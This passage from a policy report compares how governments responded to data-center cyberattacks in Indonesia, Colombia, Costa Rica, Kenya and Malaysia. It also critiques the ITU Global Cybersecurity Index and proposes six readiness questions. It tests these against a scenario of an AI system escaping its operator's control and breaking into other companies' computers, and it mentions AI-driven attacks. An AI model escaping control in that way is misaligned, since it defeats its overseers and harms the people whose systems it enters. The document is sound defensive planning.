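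Officials also seem to have had trouble working out which institutions used the data center. Early reports put the number of affected institutions at 210. By 28 June, the government's count was over 230, according to APSN (2024), a regional news archive, and Fulcrum's *Indonesia’s National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* gives 282 disrupted public services. Part of the increase may come from counting services instead of agencies, but the number was still changing after a week, even though this was a government facility with government tenants. Officials would start with less information about a private data center in Batam.

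The worst problem was the lack of backups. BSSN's head, Hinsa Siburian, told parliament that 98% of the government data in one of the two compromised data centers had not been backed up. Hinsa called this mainly a problem of governance. Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary committee, replied that having no backup was "not a lack of governance" but stupidity. According to Landian News' *Indonesia's National Data Center Hit by Ransomware Attack*, the communications ministry had offered agencies backup space, but using it was optional and many declined because they lacked the money.

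Recovery was uneven. Immigration services were working normally by 24 June, four days after the attack. About 90% of services were restored by 9 August, 50 days after the attack, according to Shafira (2024), in *Temporary National Data Center recovers 90 pct of services after June cyberattack*. The attackers released the decryption key for free on 3 July, which may have sped up recovery. Without the key, some agencies might never have recovered their files.

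It was also not always clear who was in charge. The communications ministry was responsible for the data center, a subsidiary of a state-owned telecom company operated it, and BSSN was responsible for national cybersecurity. Stratsea describes a "blame game" that grew out of these overlapping responsibilities. The president seems to have agreed that there was a problem. Setkab, the cabinet secretariat, reports that he ordered a review of the regulations on cyber operations, including BSSN's, to streamline command and control. The government also activated a response team to monitor the national data centers and their backups continuously.

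In the reference case, cutting power to the whole building could cause a smaller version of Indonesia's disaster if the hospital group or the banks had no backups elsewhere. Officials would do well to ask about backups before an emergency, since Indonesia's government didn't learn the state of its own backups until it needed them.

### IFX Networks

IFX Networks sells cloud services across Latin America. Ramirez (2023), in *Colombian Governmental Websites Hit by Cyberattack on Third-Party Service Provider IFX Networks*, calls the company US-based, while INCIBE's *Ransomware cyber attack against IFX Networks* says it is based in Bogotá and operates in 17 countries. Of the five attacks, the one on IFX comes closest to a confrontation between a government and a private, foreign-linked hosting company.

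The cyberattack on IFX Networks began at about 5 a.m. on 12 September 2023, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to Cyber Daily. Colombia's technology minister, Mauricio Lizcano, later counted 762 affected organizations in Colombia, Chile and Argentina, though other accounts list Panama instead of Argentina. Teiss reports that the Colombian health ministry's systems and the courts' websites went down, and that the judiciary suspended deadlines from 14 to 20 September. IFX said it had restored service to 90% of its clients by 21 September.

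Colombian officials then spent days asking for information. On 13 September the national procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, emailed IFX to request a detailed report on the cause, the affected services and the repair. The agency repeated the request in a letter on 14 September and raised the possibility of suspending the company's listing in the government's purchasing catalog (Colombia Compra Eficiente, 2023). The same day, the government set up a unified command post, where officials from different agencies work together on an emergency.

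On 18 September, six days after the attack began, Lizcano announced legal action. According to the minister's post, reproduced in the Latin Times, IFX had refused to hand over the malware, an account of how the attack worked and the "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that help other organizations recognize the same attacker. This is the minister's version, and IFX had legal reasons to be careful about what it said. If it is accurate, the government could not get basic technical facts from a hosting company in six days, even with a command post, a minister's attention and a large contract.

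In the reference case, officials would have one day to act and might not have a contract they could threaten to cancel. A government can stop buying cloud services from a company, but Malaysia's government could not use that pressure on a tenant that rents AI chips only to customers abroad. It would have to rely on NACSA's power to demand information, which is stronger than any power Colombia appears to have used.

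Colombia didn't have a dedicated cybersecurity agency to lead the response. Saúl Kattan, a presidential adviser quoted in The Record, criticized Congress for failing by one vote to approve such an agency. An agency might have coordinated the work better, but it could have met the same refusal unless the law let it enforce its requests.

The attack also reached Chile, where the public procurement website went down. Chile's national CSIRT said it learned of the incident from a statement by IFX, according to Ekos Negocios. That left the CSIRT in a fairly weak position, because it depended on the company's willingness to publish. Chile's 2024 cybersecurity law, which sets a three-hour deadline for early warnings, should help the next time a hosting company is attacked.

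### Costa Rica's national emergency

A ransomware attack that began at Costa Rica's finance ministry in mid-April 2022 exceeded what the small country's responders could handle. The suspected attacker, the criminal group Conti, demanded US$20 million. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* counts 27 targeted institutions, including the ministry responsible for science and technology, which the national CSIRT was part of.

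Rodrigo Chaves became president of Costa Rica on 8 May and declared a national emergency over the Conti ransomware attack the same day. By then the treasury had been without network service for about three weeks and was working by hand, according to MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*. The change of government may partly explain the delay. teiss' *Costa Rica declares national emergency amid Conti cyberattacks* describes the declaration as probably the first by any government in response to a cyberattack.

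The attacks continued despite the emergency. On 31 May a second wave struck the social security fund and, Q Costa Rica reports, threw the health care system into disarray. CCDCOE attributes this wave to a group called Hive. In January 2023 another attack encrypted 12 servers at the transport ministry. About a month later, Chaves said the country had recovered and had stronger defenses than ever, according to The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense*.

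Emergency powers let a government spend money and move staff quickly, but they do not provide technicians who know the systems. Costa Rica got some of that expertise from abroad. Spain supplied software to protect against ransomware, and the United States later committed US$25 million to strengthen the country's cybersecurity. This is encouraging for a country with a small team, although help that takes weeks or months to arrive would come too late in the reference case. Foreign engineers could still advise by phone on the first day if the team already had their contact details.

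### Kenya and Malaysia

The Kenyan attack was much less serious. On 17 November 2025, hackers replaced the pages of several government websites, including the president's, with neo-Nazi slogans. *Government confirms cyberattack, systems restored* (Tongola, 2025) reports that the sites were inaccessible for several hours. Raymond Omollo, the Interior Ministry official who chairs the cybercrime committee, signed the government's statement, according to *Gov't confirms cyberattack on State websites, insists situation is contained* (Bosire, 2025). The public response was therefore led by the committee, which has the legal powers, rather than by the regulator that hosts the national team.

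Kenyan officials had to take some of the compromised sites offline before restoring them, according to ITWeb Africa's *Cyber-attack on Kenya’s government sites*. None of the other four governments came as close to a deliberate shutdown. However, the state owned the sites, so officials didn't need a warrant and no outside company had a reason to object. Replacing a defaced web page is also far easier than recovering an encrypted database. The Nation reports that the attack didn't affect the police, the treasury or the main portal for public services.

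In Malaysia, an attack on 23 March 2025 disrupted computers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The company that operates the airport, Malaysia Airports, immediately notified NACSA and the aviation authority, according to Bernama's *FULL-SCALE PROBE LAUNCHED AFTER KLIA CYBERSECURITY THREAT, OPERATIONS UNAFFECTED* (2025). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the attackers had wanted US$10 million and that it took less than five seconds to refuse.

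Public accounts conflict on how much damage the attack caused. HKU's *Malaysian Airport's Cyber Disruption a Warning for Asia* (2025) notes that the operator said airport operations were unaffected, while Anwar called the disruption "quite heavy". BeyondMachines' *Kuala Lumpur International Airport hit by cyberattack, ransom demand* cites reports that flight displays, check-in counters and baggage handling failed and that staff worked manually for more than 10 hours. According to Bernama, NACSA's chief executive, Megat Zuhairy Megat Tajuddin, said the agency understood that operations were "not impacted" and that it would keep monitoring and supporting the company.

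NACSA may have known more than it said, since an agency that wants companies to report attacks has good reason not to embarrass one that did. If it relied on the operator's account, though, doing the same in an AI emergency would be dangerous, because a tenant might wrongly say that a workload had stopped. In the airport case, a large Malaysian company did know whom to call on a Sunday, and it made the call.

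### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers have been combining cheap AI models with hacking tools originally built to test defenses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The resulting agents work faster and more persistently than human attackers but exploit familiar weaknesses. In *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the center's technology chief warned that organizations without strong operational discipline could be overwhelmed.

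The national teams in Southeast Asia went on alert at about the same time. Malaysia's NACSA raised its threat level to medium on 4 November. On the evening of Saturday 7 November, it announced that its monitoring center was following incidents and system disruptions at several financial institutions, according to Astro Awani's *Ancaman siber kekal sederhana, NACSA perketat pemantauan*. It asked the public not to spread unverified claims about attacks. By 18 November, a minister had said that nobody had detected a significant threat to personal data or digital infrastructure so far, according to The Star's *No significant cyber threats to public data, national infrastructure detected, says Fahmi* (2026).

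Indonesia had a similar scare after social media posts about a threat to the national banking system. Putra (2026), in *Heboh Hacker Serang Perbankan, Dudung Langsung Gelar Rapat dengan BSSN*, reports that the coordinating minister for political and security affairs then called a meeting with BSSN. BSSN issued a security advisory on Sunday 8 November. By the next day, the communications ministry had sent three letters based on it, including one to users of the government's data center and cloud. Almira (2026), in *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber*, also reports that BSSN was running simulations to see whether important infrastructure could withstand attacks.

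Issuing an advisory on a Sunday and passing it on within a day is good evidence of basic readiness. But Almira also quotes the deputy communications minister as saying that the ministry was waiting for BSSN to tell it what to do. Waiting for the responsible agency is better than the confusion of 2024, though it means BSSN could delay everyone else if its staff were busy.

It is harder to show that AI has increased the teams' caseloads. Malaysia's published count ends in September, before most of the reported rise. In Indonesia, the daily rate of recorded anomalies fell by about 27%, from 15 million in 2025 to 11 million in 2026 (through 12 November). BSSN recorded about 5.5 billion anomalies in 2025, according to *BSSN Ungkap Ada 160 Ancaman Siber per Detik* (Yudha, 2026). *Anomali Serangan Siber Melonjak ke 3,46 Miliar, Kepercayaan Nasabah Sektor Keuangan Diuji* (Suheriadi, 2026) describes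 the 3.46 billion anomalies by 12 November 2026 as a surge, but compares them with an annual average of about 680 million from 2020 to 2024.

Kenya's regulator blamed a 14% increase in detected cyber threats between the second and third quarters of 2026 partly on criminals' growing use of AI. Earlier figures make that explanation look doubtful. The January–March total was higher, at 3.37 billion, and Capital FM's *CA detects 3.37bn cyber threats in first quarter* (2026) reports that this was itself a 26% fall. The peak was therefore about 4.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, well before the 14% rise. Capital FM's *Cyber threats in Kenya up 29pc to 11.1bn* (2026) gives a total for the year to June 2026 that leaves only about 0.8 billion for July–September 2025. A more than fivefold jump from one quarter to the next could easily come from a few very noisy attacks or a change in what the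 sensors count.

None of this contradicts the British warning, because a team could receive the same number of alerts while more of them involved real break-ins that needed a person's attention. Faster attacks also leave less time for each case, which event counts do not measure.

The rise matters for the reference case even if the caseloads are flat. An AI system that escaped its operator's control and broke into other companies' computers would at first look much like a criminal's agent. Hugging Face faced this problem in July, when it stopped OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. The more often criminals use agents, the more likely a team is to treat a runaway system as ordinary crime and give it no priority. NACSA's head wants Malaysia to develop its own AI expertise so that it does not depend on outside solutions when it needs to respond quickly, according to Astro Awani's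 *Malaysia perlu perkasa industri tempatan tangkis salah guna AI* (2026). Such experts could help teams distinguish a runaway system from a criminal's agent.

### Skills that carry over

The most useful skill is triage, or deciding which reports are urgent and which are false. In November 2026, Malaysian and Indonesian officials faced alarming claims on social media at the same time as real incidents or a credible global threat. They checked the claims, told the public what they could confirm, and warned the organizations most at risk. A team that does this regularly would be better placed than a trade ministry to judge whether a foreign warning about an AI workload was genuine.

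The teams' contacts would also help. NACSA already works with Malaysia's central bank, which leads on cybersecurity for the financial sector, so somebody could call the banks in the affected building before the power went off. National teams know one another, so the foreign government's team could vouch for the warning. That could shorten the two hours allowed for checking it in the optimistic timetable for Johor.

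Coordination between agencies carries over less reliably to an AI emergency. Colombia took two days to set up its command post. Indonesia had the relevant agencies in place in 2024, but they still blamed one another. Kenya coordinated a response within hours, but the problem was a simple one on the state's own websites. An AI emergency would also involve organizations that rarely take part in a cyber response, such as the electricity utility and the investment agency that knows the data centers' tenants. A CSIRT could probably bring them together.

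### What the teams have not had to do

Officials did not publicly force their way into a private data center in any of the five cases. They did not have to, because the victims were mostly government bodies or companies that wanted the attack to end. The owner of a data hall in the reference case might also want that, but its tenant could be a valuable customer that denied anything was wrong. The IFX dispute suggests that a response can move slowly when a company's interests differ from the government's, even when officials ask only for information.

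The teams also have not had to stop a workload that was using its servers as designed. Malware usually leaves traces that responders recognize, and the owners of infected machines want it removed. An AI workload may look like any other program on the tenant's machines, so responders would need the tenant or the developer to tell them which jobs to stop.

Speed also matters differently in an AI emergency than in a ransomware attack. A slow response to ransomware prolongs the damage, but the files are already encrypted and the attacker is often willing to wait for payment. An AI system might be spreading while officials hold their first meeting. A team that restored 90% of services in 50 days may have done a respectable job under the circumstances, but that is little evidence of whether it could stop an AI system within a day.

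The bias in the sample could also hide some quiet successes. A response team may have phoned a hosting company and persuaded it to disconnect a criminal's server, which is routine in many countries and good practice when the company is cooperative. Forced entry is less likely to have gone unnoticed. If officials had entered a foreign company's data hall and shut it down against the company's will, its lawyers, customers and possibly its embassy would have complained.

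## What the Global Cybersecurity Index scores show

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) places Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil in the top tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI), alongside Singapore, Japan and the United States. None of the first four has publicly shown that it could find one tenant's AI workload and stop it within a day. The index measures whether a country has certain laws, institutions and programs, and a country can have all of them without being able to shut down a data hall.

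### How the ITU calculates the scores

The ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) is the fifth edition and uses data from 2023 and 2024. It covers 193 member states and the State of Palestine, each of which can earn up to 20 points in each of five pillars:

- Legal: laws on cybercrime, data protection and critical infrastructure.
- Technical: incident-response teams and security standards.
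- Organizational: a national strategy and agencies to carry it out.
- Capacity development: awareness campaigns, education, training, research and support for the security industry.
- Cooperation: agreements with other countries, with companies and between agencies.

A contact person in each government answers 83 questions, one of which doesn't count toward the score. The possible answers are yes, partly (or in progress) and no. ITU staff check the evidence and award 1, 0.5 or 0 points. According to the ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a single relevant document, link or photo can be enough for full marks. Governments from 152 countries returned the questionnaire. For the other 42, ITU staff searched public sources and asked each government to correct the result.

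Some answers count for more than others. The ITU gave each of 140 experts a budget of points to divide among the questions they knew about, then averaged the results. About 90% of the experts worked for governments. If the weights within a pillar add up to 1, the calculation is:

Pillar score = 20 × (weight 1 × answer 1 + weight 2 × answer 2 + …)

The overall score is the sum of the five pillar scores, so strong pillars can make up for weak ones. A country with no legal or technical measures could score 60, which is enough for Tier 3. The 82 scored questions are worth about 1.2 points each on average, so a country could answer no to four questions of average weight and still score just over 95, the threshold for the top tier.

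| Tier | Score | Countries worldwide | Countries compared here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "role-modelling" | 95–100 | 46 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya, Brazil |
| 2, "advancing" | 85 to under 95 | 29 | Mexico, Uruguay |
| 3, "establishing" | 55 to under 85 | 49 | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica |
| 4, "evolving" | 20 to under 55 | 56 | None |
| 5, "building" | Under 20 | 14 | None |

These are still the latest results. The ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and tentatively schedules publication for late 2027.

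The ITU used to rank countries but switched to tiers at its members' request. It notes that the differences between scores can be very narrow and subject to error. Mexico is in Tier 2, which spans 10 points, and Chile is in Tier 3, which spans 30, so Mexico's lead could be anything from a fraction of a point to nearly 40 points.

The tiers are also a poor measure of experience. Ukraine has had more practice with serious cyberattacks than almost any other country, yet it is in Tier 3 with Chile and New Zealand. Kenya is a tier above Canada and Switzerland, but this does not mean that Kenyan officials would handle an emergency better than Swiss ones.

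The highest GCI scores are so close to the maximum that they leave little room to tell countries apart. The Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Index* gives Malaysia's GCI score as 99. In the previous edition of the GCI, Malaysia scored 98.06 and ranked eighth in the world, according to Business Standard's *Malaysia among top ten countries in cybersecurity due to global cooperation*. Even if Malaysia acquired every ability that the reference case calls for, its score could rise by at most about one point.

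### The most relevant indicators

None of the indicators the ITU describes concerns locating a private data center, identifying its tenants or shutting it down. The table lists the closest ones, with the number of countries that have each.

| What the ITU counts | Countries | Use in the reference case | What a country could still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure regulations | 104 | A basis for demanding records or giving orders | Power over a hall that nobody has designated |
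| National incident-response team | 139 | Somebody to receive the warning | Authority to enter a private building |
| National cybersecurity agency | 161 | Somebody to take charge | Authority over private companies |
| Collaboration between agencies | 122 | A way to reach other ministries | Contacts at the utility and the investment agency |
| National cybersecurity audits, with a strategy and action plan | 64 | Practice in inspecting computer systems | Audits of private data centers |
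| International cybersecurity agreements | 166 | A way to check a foreign warning | Any promise to act on it |

Some of these measures may be weaker in practice than on paper, because officials won't use an agreement during an incident if they don't know about it. When ITU staff checked the answers on international agreements, they found that many countries had joined, or were joining, agreements that their own contact person didn't know about.

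The index also counts cyber drills, which would be its most useful item if the drills covered cutting power to a data center. But a team can earn credit for practicing how to restore a hacked ministry's systems, which wouldn't teach anyone which breaker supplies which tenant or who at the utility can authorize a disconnection.

A country could score 100 if it had everything in the table, ran awareness campaigns, taught cybersecurity in primary schools, paid for research and had a strategy for protecting children online. It could still have no list of its data centers, no law that lets an official enter one without a criminal investigation, and no official who had ever ordered a private company to shut down its servers. If a foreign government called at night with a warning, the national team would answer but have nobody to pass the warning to.

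Like this imaginary country, Malaysia has a near-perfect score and doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users. But it also has strengths that the index doesn't count. In November, officials searched investment records for blacklisted tenants, and the utility knows how much power each large site draws. This information would be more useful in the reference case than most of what the index counts, so a high score can fail to reflect a country's relevant abilities as well as its gaps.

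### Indonesia's score and the 2024 ransomware attack

The ITU placed Indonesia in Tier 1 using data from 2023 and 2024. Ransomware hit the country's temporary national data center in June 2024, and the ITU published the index that September, about a month after the government had restored 90% of services.

One incident doesn't prove that the score was wrong. Indonesia had a cybersecurity agency (BSSN), a national response team and rules on vital infrastructure, which are the kinds of things the index counts. But the attack showed that these measures guarantee little, since many agencies had no backups.

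Indonesia also had fewer public bodies with response teams than its top score might suggest. In GovInsider's *Can the Indonesian government secure its growing number of digital systems?*, a BSSN official estimates that about 97% of ministries, agencies and local governments had a response team in 2025, up from about 42% a year earlier. By that estimate, more than half had no team of their own when Indonesia reached Tier 1. GovInsider adds that BSSN can test systems and recommend repairs but has limited authority to punish anyone who ignores it.

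Indonesia is still preparing a stronger cybersecurity law. *The militarization of Indonesia's cybersecurity framework* (2025), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, reports that by October 2025 the government had finished drafting a bill for parliament to consider in 2026. The article argues that parts of the draft threaten democracy and the rule of law. If so, passing the bill could improve Indonesia's legal score while giving the government new powers it could abuse.

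BSSN has a strong interest in the score. In its strategic plan, *Rencana Strategis Badan Siber dan Sandi Negara Tahun 2025-2029* (2025), the agency explains that it used the GCI to measure success on its first goal for the previous period, improving Indonesia's cybersecurity. It acknowledges that incidents such as the 2024 attack, which caused long immigration queues, damaged the country's image. In the same plan, it rates its performance on the cybersecurity goal as good because Indonesia had met all of its GCI targets.

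BSSN lists the steps it took to support the score. Some are substantial, such as the four regulations it issued in 2023 on vital infrastructure and related subjects. BSSN also lists its participation in the ITU's expert group, which worked on the questions, weights and tiers for the fifth edition in 2022.

This isn't evidence of cheating. The ITU invites all its members to send experts, so one country's expert could hardly shift the group's average. It also didn't show countries the weights while they were answering the questions. The larger problem is that the experts mostly work for the governments being scored, so they have little reason to propose questions that most of those governments would fail.

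### Chile's tier and its new law

Chile has the lowest index tier of the seven countries with major data centers or plans for them, although it has one of the stronger cybersecurity laws in the group. Brazil and Indonesia, which have no comparable law, are two tiers higher.

Timing explains part of this. The ITU began inviting answers in March 2023, and Chile passed its law in 2024, so the law may have earned full marks, half marks as work in progress, or none. Barros (2024), in *Ciberseguridad*, found that Chile compared best with the rest of Latin America in the legal pillar and credited recent reforms, which is some reason to think the law helped. Chile's weakest pillars were technical measures and cooperation.

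In December 2024, Barros still described the launch of the new agency, ANCI, as a future challenge. Tier 3 may have been a fair rating for a country that had passed a good law but not yet implemented it. The rating is probably out of date now that ANCI is running. If the sixth edition appears on schedule, governments and investors will have relied on the old rating for three years.

Chile and Indonesia show the risk of reading too much into low and high scores, respectively. Scores near the bottom may still be more informative, because a government with no response team, cybersecurity agency or cybercrime law would almost certainly struggle in an emergency.

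### The ITU's defense

A high score in the Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI) means that a country has taken more of the measures on the ITU's list. The index doesn't measure how well a law works or whether anyone applies it. The ITU's FAQ gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement.

In the foreword to the 2024 edition, Cosmas Luckyson Zavazava, who directs the ITU's development bureau, writes that "simply committing to action is not enough" and that making the measures effective is a crucial next step. The ITU also asks governments to favor high-impact work over "surface-level documents or campaigns".

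This is a good answer to anyone who blames the ITU for the 2024 attack on Indonesia. Starting with commitments is also reasonable, because it is easier to check whether a law exists in 194 countries than whether it works. An index that required ITU staff to observe a drill in every country would be expensive, and many governments would refuse to take part. The ITU can also point to a 27% rise in the average score since 2020, to 65.7, and to the 139 countries that had a national response team by 2024.

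But other organizations use the scores in ways the ITU advises against. The Internet Society describes the score as an estimate of a country's ability "to prevent and manage cyber incidents". BSSN treats it as a measure of how secure Indonesia is. The ITU makes this mistake easier by calling its top tier "role-modelling", which suggests that other countries should copy Indonesia's security and not just its legislation.

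The ITU keeps the submitted evidence confidential, and no country can dispute another's score. Confidentiality may make governments more candid, since attackers could use a list of their weaknesses. But outsiders cannot tell whether a government earned a full point for a national drill by submitting a detailed report or a photograph of a meeting.

### What other assessments show

The Estonian e-Governance Academy's National Cyber Security Index (NCSI) also rates countries out of 100. Unlike the ITU, the academy puts each country's evidence online. Lani reports in *Building cyber resilience* that the index now covers 154 countries. Its results for three countries are very different from the ITU's.

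| Country | GCI 2024 | NCSI 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Tier 1 (95–100) | 85.00, ranked 28th |
| Chile | Tier 3 (55 to under 85) | 85.00, ranked 25th |
| Indonesia | Tier 1 (95–100) | 47.50, ranked 84th |

Chile scores much higher here partly because its assessment is newer. e-Governance Academy's *Chile* (October 2025) cites the 2024 law as evidence for at least six indicators. One of them comes closer to measuring inspection than anything in the GCI. It requires an authority with enforcement powers to check compliance with security rules, through audits or similar assessments, at least once every three years. Chile received all 3 points for this indicator.

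Indonesia received 0 of 3 points for an earlier version of this indicator. In its April 2023 assessment, the e-Governance Academy found no evidence of an authority that could supervise both public and private digital services. This finding, which the GCI did not show, raised doubts about whether officials could give orders to a private data center.

The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia tumbles in cybersecurity ranking* (2026) reports that Indonesia scored 63.64 and ranked 48th in 2023. In November 2023, the e-Governance Academy introduced a new method with different indicators and weights, then began adding countries again in batches. Indonesia's score could therefore have dropped from 63.64 to 47.50 even if its cybersecurity had not worsened.

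Some NCSI scores are also odd. e-Governance Academy's *Singapore* (2025) gives the country 9 of 15 points for cybersecurity policy, while Chile has all 15. Few specialists would consider Singapore's policy that much weaker. Chilean officials supplied Chile's evidence, while Singapore's came from a "cooperation partner", who may have had less access or less reason to look for every document. Barros also doubts the method, noting that the Dominican Republic and Ghana ranked above Chile in 2024. The NCSI places Chile far ahead of Indonesia, while the GCI places it well behind. Neither result reliably predicts which country could stop a data center.

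The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank, which last assessed Latin American countries in 2025, use a University of Oxford maturity model that places each part of a country's cybersecurity at one of five stages. Unlike the GCI's answers of yes, partly or no, these stages can distinguish a plan that officials have just written from one they have used and revised. But even a high grade for crisis management wouldn't show that officials had practiced responding to an incident at a private data center.

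A catalogue from the GFCE, an international forum for building cybersecurity capacity, lists eight tools for assessing a country's capacity, including one from the World Bank and one from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### Do higher scores mean better outcomes?

There is little evidence that a higher score leads to better incident response. The ITU lists several related questions for further research, including how to judge the effectiveness of cybersecurity work in the short term. If it had good evidence that its scores predicted results, it would presumably have cited it.

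The incidents in these countries don't show whether countries with higher scores recover faster. Indonesia is in Tier 1 and Colombia is in Tier 3. Indonesia took far longer to recover from its attack than the hosting company IFX Networks says it needed after the one that hit Colombia. But IFX is a private company, its attackers may have done less damage, and many Indonesian agencies had no backups. Kenya, also in Tier 1, recovered within hours, but from a much simpler attack.

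Attack counts wouldn't show whether countries with higher scores handle attacks better. A country with better sensors detects more attacks, so an improvement in detection could look like a rise in attacks. A fairer study would test whether organizations in higher-scoring countries detect and contain attacks faster than similar organizations facing similar attacks in lower-scoring countries. Governments would have to release incident times that many now keep private.

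### Six questions the index could ask

The ITU could cover the missing abilities with six questions and keep its current scoring. The main change would be to give half a point for a law or plan and a full point only for a demonstration.

| Question | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials list every data center above 1 MW? | A register of addresses and owners | The register matches the utility's records, and somebody answers the listed numbers at night |
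| Can they identify a hall's tenant and end users? | Owners and tenants must keep customer lists | Officials obtain the names for a randomly chosen hall within two hours |
| Can they enter? | The law covers private data centers that nobody has designated | An official obtains permission within hours on a public holiday |
| Can they order one tenant's servers to stop? | The law names the official and covers halls with only foreign customers | The official issues a valid order during a drill, and a court can review it quickly |
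| Can somebody carry out the order and confirm it? | The owner and utility have agreed on a procedure | A drill in the past two years went from warning to confirmed stop within a day |
| Can the building's other customers recover? | Officials know which hospitals and banks use the building | Those customers have tested their backups in the past year |

The 1 MW threshold would exclude most office server rooms. Under the assumptions in the earlier worked example, a 1 MW site could run about 550 H100s, so some smaller sites that matter would be missing from the register. A lower threshold would include them, but officials would have many more entries to keep up to date.

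Governments could try to game these questions too, for example by holding the drill at a friendly company that knew it was coming. An outside observer should choose which hall is tested and when. A government could also use the fourth question to justify a power that it then turned on critics, much as Kenya's regulator switched off television stations in 2025. A country should therefore get the full point only if the power is subject to court review.

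Adding the six questions to the overall score would have little effect. If every question had equal weight, a country that now scores 100 but has none of the six abilities would earn 82 of 88 points, a score of 93.2. It would drop only to Tier 2, and most readers would never learn why. The ITU would do better to publish the six answers separately, perhaps without details that would help an attacker.

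The ITU probably can't add the six questions before the seventh edition. According to its *Invitation to join the Expert Group* (2026), experts were to discuss the sixth edition's questions between May and July, and data collection was due to start in August. Governments can answer the six questions themselves before the seventh edition, and the drill would take about a day.
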